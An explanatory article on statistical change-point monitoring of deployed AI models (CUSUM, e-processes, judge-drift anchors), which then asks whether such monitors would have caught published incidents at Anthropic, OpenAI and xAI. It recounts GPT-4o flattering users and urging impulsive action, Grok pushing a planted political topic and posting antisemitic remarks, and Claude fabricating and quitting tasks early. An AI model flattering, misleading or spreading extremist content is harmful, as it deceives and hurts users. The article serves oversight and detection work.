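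This average climb is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence of a change one observation provides on average. For a refusal rate that goes from *p* to *q*, it is

*D* = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

A threshold equal to the logarithm of the target run length guarantees at least that run length. For a million answers the threshold is 13.8, and a total that climbs by *D* per answer gets there after about 13.8/*D* answers. In general,

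detection delay ≈ ln(average run length) / *D*.

Xie and colleagues explain that no method can do much better when the target run length is very long. The table applies the formula to a model that originally refuses 2 per cent of requests.

| Refusal rate after the update | KL divergence | Delay, run length of one million | Delay, run length of one billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.0022 | 6,200 answers | 9,400 answers |
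| 4% | 0.0079 | 1,740 answers | 2,610 answers |
| 8% | 0.053 | 260 answers | 390 answers |
| 15% | 0.18 | 76 answers | 114 answers |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. The size of the change affects the delay much more. At 1,000 answers a day, the operator would detect a rise to 15 per cent within two hours but would need six days to detect a rise to 3 per cent.

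*Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the formula only as a first approximation for high thresholds, and here it is pessimistic. A single answer carries so little evidence that, for the rise to 4 per cent, a threshold of 13.8 produces a run length of well over 100 million rather than a million. Lowering the threshold until the run length was a million would cut the delay to about 1,000 answers for a rise to 4 per cent and about 60 for a rise to 15 per cent.

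More informative measurements shorten the delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses CUSUM to find the point in a text where a model starts making things up. It takes 33 measurements of each token and estimates a KL divergence of about 3.5, more than 400 times that of one answer in the 4 per cent example.

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent and that the operator knows both refusal rates. Errors in the old rate are more dangerous. If the model had always refused 3 per cent of requests instead of the assumed 2, the total would drift upwards without any change in behaviour, and a false alarm would come after about 9,000 answers on average. An estimate based on 200 answers could easily be wrong by one percentage point. Errors in the new rate mostly delay detection. A monitor designed for a rise to 4 per cent would take about 160 answers to detect a rise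 to 15 per cent, compared with 76 for a monitor designed for that larger rise. It would never detect a fall in the refusal rate.

Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, describe a monitor that requires neither rate in advance. It checks the data against every constant rate the model might have had all along, and raises an alarm only when the data contradict all of them. They prove that the delay is about as short as the formula gives, provided the change comes late enough for the monitor to have estimated the old rate.

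### Betting against "no change"

Richter and colleagues used an e-process to compare an old model with a new one. In general, an e-process can be thought of as the wealth of a gambler who bets that something has changed. The gambler starts with 1 and, before each answer, bets that the model will refuse more often than the baseline rate *μ*. After *n* answers, the gambler has

[1 + *λ*₁(*x*₁ − *μ*)] × [1 + *λ*₂(*x*₂ − *μ*)] × … × [1 + *λ*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *μ*)],

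where *x* is 1 for a refusal and 0 for any other answer. Each *λ* is the size of a bet, which the gambler may choose using earlier answers but not the next one.

With a baseline of 2 per cent and a *λ* of 1.02, a refusal doubles the gambler's wealth and any other answer reduces it by about 2 per cent. If the rate is still 2 per cent, gains and losses cancel out on average whatever the betting strategy, so average wealth stays at 1 and at most one gambler in 20 can ever reach 20. This is Ville's inequality, and it means that setting the alarm at 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5 per cent. If refusals have risen to 4 per cent, a gambler who starts at the time of the change reaches 20 after about 380 answers.

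A gambler who starts betting long before the change takes much longer to detect it. CUSUM adds the logarithms of the same two factors, 0.693 and −0.0206, but never lets its total fall below zero. The gambler's wealth has no such floor, so after 10,000 answers at the old rate it would be so low that the monitor would need about 8,400 answers at the new rate to raise an alarm.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new gambler with every observation and adding up their wealth:

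*M*ₙ = (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1) × [1 + *λ*ₙ(*x*ₙ − *μ*)].

Raising an alarm when the e-detector's total reaches one million guarantees an average run length of at least one million. This guarantee is weaker than that of a single e-process, because an e-detector is allowed to raise a false alarm eventually. In exchange, the delay after a long quiet period is much shorter.

Either method can be used without knowing the exact distribution of the data. Shin and colleagues applied theirs to the points by which the basketball team the Cleveland Cavaliers won or lost each game. They assumed only that no margin would exceed 80 points and that the team had been losing by at least one point on average. They set the guaranteed run length to 1,000 games, which is more than ten seasons, and the detector raised an alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned.

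Betting also makes a poor choice of measurement easier to correct, because the operator can change the measurement midway, as long as the choice depends only on past data. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) warns that a poorly chosen measurement may have almost no power to detect a shift.

### When the AI judge changes

Many companies use one language model, called a judge, to score another model's answers. If the scores drop, the answers may have become worse, or the judge's provider may have updated the judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to tell which happened.

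Li sets aside 200 answers that people have already scored and calls them anchors. After every fifth new answer, the judge scores one anchor chosen at random, and an e-process tracks the gap between the judge's score and the human score. The anchors and their human scores never change, so only a change in the judge can alter the average gap.

To test this, Li replaced Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is slightly more lenient. The change raised average scores by at most 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. Li compared the e-process with two older methods on the same anchor scores. The first was a rolling z-test, which compares the average of recent scores with the baseline at the 5 per cent level after every observation. The second was Page–Hinkley, a method related to CUSUM, with a threshold that Li calibrated on 60 unchanged streams. The table gives results for answers from AI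 assistants and for summaries, with 60 simulated streams for each.

| Monitor | False alarms, assistants | False alarms, summaries | Change detected, assistants | Change detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% | 67% | 73% | 83% |
| Calibrated Page–Hinkley | 8% | 3% | 8% | 40% |
| E-process | 3% | 3% | 97% | 83% |

The z-test's detections mean little, because it raised alarms almost as often when nothing had changed. The e-process did far better than Page–Hinkley, but it typically took about 500 answers, or 100 anchor scores, to raise the alarm after the change.

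The comparison also depends on which methods are included. In *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026), Page–Hinkley with its default settings raised false alarms on 99.6 per cent of 10,000 simulated streams, compared with 3.8 per cent for an e-process. But ADWIN, an older method that adjusts how much past data it uses and that Li did not include, raised them on 0.9 per cent and detected an abrupt change after 27 observations, compared with 77 for the e-process. Farran points out that ADWIN's guarantee covers each window of data rather than the whole stream, so its advantage might not last over a longer period.

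If the main monitor raises an alarm first, a change in the judge can be mistaken for a change in the product. Li's rule therefore waits after an alarm about the answers, and attributes the change to the judge if the anchors also trigger an alarm within a set number of answers. Li tested this by telling the judge to mark more strictly, which lowered most of its scores. With a wait of 50 answers, the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on the assistant data. With a wait of 300, it did so in 10 of 120 runs on the assistant data and none of the 120 runs on summaries.

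The method needs many anchors. In a test with a simulated change in the judge, Li used only 50 anchors and scored one after every 20 answers, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs. If the judge and the product change at about the same time, the method by design reports only the judge's change. The operator then has to establish a new baseline for the judge before trusting any alarm about the product. Operators can avoid most of this trouble by running a downloaded judge on their own computers, where nobody else can update it.

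### A change that averages hide

Li also simulated a mild drop in quality that affected only one topic. A monitor with a separate e-process for each topic and type of score detected the drop, but one that combined all topics never did, even when the expensive judge scored 30 per cent of the answers.

A change in one topic is diluted in the overall rate, as it is in a partial rollout. Suppose refusals rise from 2 to 15 per cent on one of six equally common topics. The overall rate rises only to about 4.2 per cent, which takes about 1,500 answers to detect. A separate monitor for that topic needs about 76 answers on it, or about 460 answers across all topics. Six such monitors together don't raise more false alarms than the single one, because each covers only a sixth of the traffic. But the operator has to choose the right categories in advance. Li's anchor monitor combines all topics, so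 it could miss a judge that had changed only on questions about code, for example.

### 135 alarms in 135 runs

Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, tested a monitor of this kind on real data and got much worse results. They ran three AI forecasting models on five datasets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. A filter corrected the forecasts as new data arrived, and an e-process tracked the size of the errors. They tested each combination with three versions of the monitor and three random seeds, for a total of 135 runs. In theory, about 7 runs should have raised a false alarm, but all 135 raised at least one. In the complete version of the system, half of the first alarms came within 460 steps.

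Exchangeability, the assumption that failed, means that every order of the observations is equally likely. It holds for independent observations from a fixed distribution, but Han and Qu's forecast errors violated it because large errors tended to follow other large errors. Each forecast covered 96 steps and overlapped the next in 95 of them, so neighbouring errors shared most of their data. The filter also kept adjusting in response to earlier errors.

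Two control experiments support this explanation. When Han and Qu gave the monitor independent random scores, it raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the software was working. When they ran the whole system on artificial data with no drift, it raised alarms in all 60 runs. The real data provide weaker evidence because Han and Qu had not established that the data were free of changes, so some of the alarms may have been correct. The 135 runs also come from only five datasets.

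E-detectors did no better. Han and Qu replayed the same 135 runs with thresholds of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000, and every run had alarms at all three. At 10,000, the typical run had 320 alarms, although in theory it should have had at most about five.

The alarms also did damage, because the system automatically responded to them by adapting faster. During one disturbance in the weather data, this made one forecasting model's error about 12 times as large as without the monitor. An operator who lets an alarm trigger an automatic rollback takes a similar risk.

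### Live traffic and market data

Li's monitor avoids Han and Qu's problem by drawing anchors at random. As long as the judge stays the same, the expected value of the next anchor score doesn't depend on earlier scores. An operator can get similar protection by sending fixed prompts in random order, each in a new conversation. This does not remove daily and weekly cycles like those Tschisgale and Wulff found in GPT-4o's scores.

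In live traffic, repeated or related requests can make CUSUM overcount evidence. If a software fault sends every request twice and the model treats both copies alike, CUSUM counts each piece of evidence twice, so a total of 13.8 represents only 6.9 of real evidence. The guaranteed run length then falls from one million answers to about 1,000 pairs. The problem is milder when people rephrase a refused request or ask about the same news story.

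An alarm on live traffic may also reflect a change in users' requests or, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, in the documents a system retrieves. One remedy is the design of Richter and colleagues, which sends each new prompt to both the old and the new model, so that a change in what people ask affects both. This works only if the operator still has access to the old model or an unaltered copy.

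In markets, the clustering of volatile days has the same effect. According to *Modeling Financial Volatility in the Presence of Abrupt Changes* (2012), methods that assume independent observations can find an unusually high number of false break points for this reason. *Testing for Change in Stochastic Volatility with Long Range Dependence* (2017) reports that a CUSUM test for changes in variance had "severe size distortions", meaning that its real false-alarm rate was far from the intended one. A common remedy is to model the clusters first and then test what is left over, but the false-alarm guarantee then depends on how accurate the model is.

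Han and Qu recommend testing any such monitor on data in which nothing has changed, for as long as the operator plans to use it. An operator can easily do this for a language model by running the monitor on a downloaded model with fixed weights and software and counting the alarms. Financial researchers can do this only with simulated prices, because they have no real market that they know stayed unchanged.

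## Would these methods have caught the known AI incidents?

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, have each published accounts of changes that made their products worse in 2025 or 2026. The accounts give causes and dates, so one can work out which measurements would have moved and which tests could have detected the change. No company appears to have run the methods described above on its own incident data, so the verdicts below are inferences from the published facts, sometimes combined with assumed failure rates.

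### Anthropic's three serving bugs, August–September 2025

The first bug began on August 5, 2025, when some short requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer texts. According to Anthropic, this affected 0.8 per cent of the model's requests at first. On August 29, a routine change to how the company spread requests across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16 per cent during one hour on August 31. Anthropic deployed a fix on September 4.

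Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations missed the fault, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

Anthropic did not publish failure rates, so the table assumes that Claude fails 10 per cent of requests on the right servers and 30 per cent on the wrong ones. It uses the delay formula for CUSUM, with an average run length of one million answers.

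| Share of requests on the wrong servers | Overall failure rate | Graded answers needed to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | 976,000 |
| 16% | 13.2% | 2,600 |
| 100% | 30% | 90 |

The formula overestimates the number of answers needed, especially for tiny changes. Lowering the threshold until the run length was exactly one million would cut the first figure to about 140,000 and the second to about 1,400. Even then, Anthropic would have had to grade almost 6,000 answers a day to detect the bug before it got worse on August 29.

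Counting conversations with repeated failures would also have detected the bug from fewer answers than tracking the average failure rate. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up requests usually went there too, so failures would have clustered in a few conversations. Suppose every conversation has ten answers, all from the same kind of server. With the same assumed rates, at least five of the ten answers fail in 0.16 per cent of conversations on the right servers and 15 per cent on the wrong ones. If 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, counting these conversations would detect the bug after about 39,000 conversations, or 390,000 answers, compared with 976,000 answers using the average failure rate. The real advantage would be smaller, because some tasks are hard enough to cause repeated failures on any server.

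An outsider testing the endpoint would have had little chance of detecting the problem in the first three weeks. A monitor that sent one request an hour would have reached a wrong server on only 17.5 per cent of days, and one odd answer among 24 hardly changes a daily average. Users were more likely to reach one because they sent so many requests. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

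The second bug, introduced on August 25, was the faulty setting that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers and also caused obvious syntax errors in code. It would have been much easier to detect, because such characters almost never appear normally and a simple program can count them. If the bug raised their frequency from one answer in 100,000 to one in 1,000, CUSUM would need about 3,800 answers to detect the change, without any grading. Anthropic rolled the change back on September 2 and has since added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

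The bug did not affect other companies' platforms that offer the same models, so an outsider could have sent the same prompts to Anthropic and to one of those platforms on the same day and compared the responses with a two-sample test. This would not have required any earlier data.

The third bug came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic deployed on August 25 or 26 (its account gives both dates). The code exposed a hidden fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes made the shortcut drop the top one. This happened only in certain models and when certain numbers of requests were processed together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4.

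A suitable test would be to ask the model questions with one obvious answer at temperature 0, many times and at different hours, and count the wrong answers. Log-probability tracking might have missed this bug. If the software calculates the log probabilities before the faulty step, they look normal even when the model then picks the wrong token.

Structural-break tests would have been too slow to catch most of the known incidents. Willison (2025) notes that, according to Anthropic's status notice, Claude Opus 4.1 was degraded for 56.5 hours. A daily series would contain only two or three observations from that period.

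### Three changes to Claude Code, March–April 2026

The following spring, users again complained that Claude had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products.

| Change | In effect | Measurement most likely to move |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Amount of reasoning and waiting time per turn |
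| Bug that repeatedly deleted older reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 – April 10 | Repeated steps and usage in resumed sessions |
| Length limits in the system prompt | April 16 – April 20 | Words between actions and in final answers |

Anthropic reports that none of these changes affected its API, the endpoint that outside programs use. Claude Code sends its requests to the API, and the changes were in what it sent. A test that sent its own prompts to the API would correctly have raised no alarm, because the model there had not changed. Only a monitor that ran Claude Code itself could have detected the changes.

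The first change did not need to be detected, because Anthropic announced it in the product and a spokesperson told users that it was in the changelog, as Fortune (2026) reported on April 14. The harm was harder to judge. In the company's tests, intelligence was slightly lower and waits were much shorter on most tasks, which seemed a reasonable trade-off until users objected.

The second change was hard to detect. The bug appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour, so a test that worked straight through a task would never have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also hid it from Anthropic's engineers, who took over a week to find the cause. Deleting the reasoning also stopped the system from reusing earlier processing, and Anthropic believes this is why users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Sessions that keep less reasoning should normally use less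 of the limit. A turbulence index that tracked both quantities might have flagged the unusual combination of less reasoning and higher usage, if someone had calculated it separately for resumed sessions.

For the third change, an operator could have detected the shorter answers within hours by counting words, but that would have shown only that the instruction worked. The damage to code quality was much harder to detect. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem, and a 3 per cent drop appeared only during the investigation, in one of a broader set of evaluations.

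A drop of that size takes a lot of data to establish. If the old version solves 80 per cent of tasks and the new one 77 per cent, the sample-size formula used earlier for refusals gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,900

independent tasks for each version, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop at the 5 per cent level. If Anthropic meant 3 per cent of the original score, a fall from 80 to 77.6, the number rises to about 4,500. Giving both versions the same tasks helps a great deal. If the two versions get different results on a tenth of the tasks, about 870 tasks are enough to detect a three-point drop.

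MarginLab, an independent company, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks every day. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists the thresholds for a significant change in the pass rate as 13.8 percentage points for one day's results, 4.8 for a week's and 2.3 for four weeks'. The length limits lasted four days, so they covered 200 results. With a pass rate near 50 per cent, a three-point drop over those four days would have reached significance only about 13 per cent of the time.

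Anthropic could easily have told people about the change. InfoQ (2026) quotes a user who asked it to announce changes to the system prompt, because its published benchmarks were based on an older one.

### A break in one user's logs

For *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026), a heavy user of Claude Code, had Claude look for the break in 6,852 of his own sessions from January 30 to April 1, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). The analysis dates the decline in quality to March 8. Claude Code had begun hiding the model's reasoning from users on March 5, and the hidden share passed half on March 8. The analysis concludes that the model was reasoning less, and that hiding the reasoning kept users from seeing it.

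One of its measurements is simple and informative. A careful programmer reads the surrounding code before changing it, so the analysis counts how many files Claude read for each edit. From the week of February 2 to the week of March 30, the weekly figures were

6.3, 5.2, 2.8, 3.2, 2.5, 2.2, 1.7, 2.0, 1.6.

These figures do not put the break at March 8. The simple dating method from the beginning, which picks the split with the smallest squared error, chooses the split before the week of February 16. The total error there is 2.7, compared with 11.3 for a split at March 8 and 21.3 for no split. (An even higher figure of 21.8 for the last days of January would pull the break earlier still, but it covers only three days.)

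Other evidence in the analysis is weaker. A script that blocked Claude from stopping early, by looking for phrases such as "good stopping point", went off 173 times after March 8 and never before. But benvanik wrote the script because of the problem and added each phrase after an incident, so we can infer little from the lack of earlier triggers about how often Claude had used those phrases. The counts are also inconsistent, since the categories add up to 149 and the daily figures to 176.

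His workload also changed. In February he ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. The "good" period to February 12 contains about 1,200 edits, while the next three weeks contain about 14,400. Some of the fall in reading may reflect different tasks.

bcherny, a member of the Claude Code team, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display and not how much the model reasoned. He pointed instead to two other changes. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had begun deciding for itself how long to think, and in early March the default effort had dropped to medium. The first date fits the logs better than March 8 does. The analysis estimates that the typical length of the reasoning had already fallen by 67 per cent by late February, before either the hiding or the lower default.

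Anthropic's later account of the incident lists the lower default but not the February change. But after reading five transcripts from another user, bcherny reported that the model had sometimes reasoned too little, and had not reasoned on the turns where it made things up, even though the user had set the effort to high. So benvanik was probably right that less reasoning was part of the problem, but wrong about which change had caused it. His logs show that a user can detect a break well from records of an agent's actions, but can easily blame it on the most visible change near that date.

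### GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) attributes this to several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users tend to like being agreed with.

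OpenAI watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about a day.

None of the evaluations that OpenAI ran before release tracked sycophancy. Their results generally looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. A monitor of user satisfaction, such as a CUSUM set to detect a rise in thumbs-down ratings, would therefore have moved further from its alarm threshold.

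With the right measurement, the statistics would have been easy. An operator could send prompts in which the user states a mistaken belief, and count how often the model agrees. If agreement rose from 20 to 40 per cent (again, invented figures), about 80 answers from each version would be enough to detect the change. The behaviour test by Richter and colleagues would suit this well and work before release. Data were not scarce, since 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

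A test for any change at all would probably have raised an alarm on the first day, since the update altered the model's weights. OpenAI already knew about the update and would have learned nothing from the alarm, but it would have been of some use to outsiders, because OpenAI had expected a subtle effect and had not announced the update prominently. Outsiders would still have needed to read the model's answers to find out what had changed.

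### Grok's system prompts, 2025

xAI had three incidents with Grok in six months, all of which it traced to instructions or code around the model. In February 2025, Grok began ignoring sources that accused Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineering lead blamed an employee's instruction, as *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* recounts, and the company removed it as soon as users pointed it out.

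At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the prompt for the version of Grok that replies to posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI called the change unauthorised and said it directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa.

The third incident peaked on July 8, when Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update containing outdated code. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an old instruction in this code led Grok to copy the tone and context of posts on X, including extremist ones.

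Of the three changes, the May one would have been the easiest for a monitor with fixed prompts to catch, because it brought one subject into many conversations. If one answer in ten had mentioned that subject, compared with one in 100,000 before, CUSUM would have raised an alarm after about 17 answers. Nobody would have known in advance which phrase to count, but a two-sample test on the text of the answers does not need one. The February change affected very few questions, so a monitor would have missed it unless its prompts included a question about who spreads misinformation.

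Grok's July fault depended on what it was replying to. Fixed prompts would have caught it only if they included extremist posts, which a set of ordinary questions would leave out. Live traffic did contain such posts, but an operator would have had to compare replies to similar posts before and after the update, because the posts themselves might have become more extreme.

A program can detect an unauthorised edit to a system prompt without statistics, by comparing the prompt in use with the last approved version every minute and reporting any difference. This check would have caught the May change almost at once, and probably the February one if nobody had approved it. It would not have stopped the July incident if the outdated instruction had arrived in an approved update.

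After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a round-the-clock team for bad answers that its automated systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The July incident followed within two months. Published prompts do not always show what caused a behaviour. Around the time of the May incident, Grok questioned the historical consensus on the Holocaust's death toll, and xAI did not clarify whether the same edit was responsible (The Decoder, 2025).

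### Build-up and first signals

None of these incidents shows a build-up in the model's outputs before the change that caused it. The closest case is benvanik's logs, in which Claude read less and less code for weeks before March 8, but an earlier product change and a growing workload can explain that. In August 2025, complaints began more than three weeks before the worst of the misrouting, but they came from a fault that already existed, and no one could have used them to predict the server change of August 29.

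OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, by contrast, seems to have had no single break. Users reported that it was getting worse from around September 15, 2025, when OpenAI launched a new model for it. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes the team's investigation, which found several small causes instead of one large one. Some older hardware performed slightly worse. A growing share of sessions ran so long that the software replaced the conversation with a summary, and the model did worse after each summary. In fewer than 0.25 per cent of sessions, a bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence.

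A search for a single break date would have been misleading here, but a comparison with a fixed baseline could have detected the slow rise in summaries. The team also found two extra line breaks in the model's tool descriptions. Although it concluded that they did no harm, a sensitive log-probability test on that text might well have flagged them.

Users gave the first usable signal in both Anthropic incidents, in Grok's February incident and in the Codex case. With GPT-4o, the first signal came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial with users had gone well. Automated tests did not give the first signal in any of the incidents where the companies' accounts make the order clear, though people rarely write about faults that tests catch before release.

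A provider's deployment logs contain the most precise dates of its changes but do not show which change caused harm. Complaints about Claude rose sharply on August 29, 2025, the same day as a server change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change looked routine.
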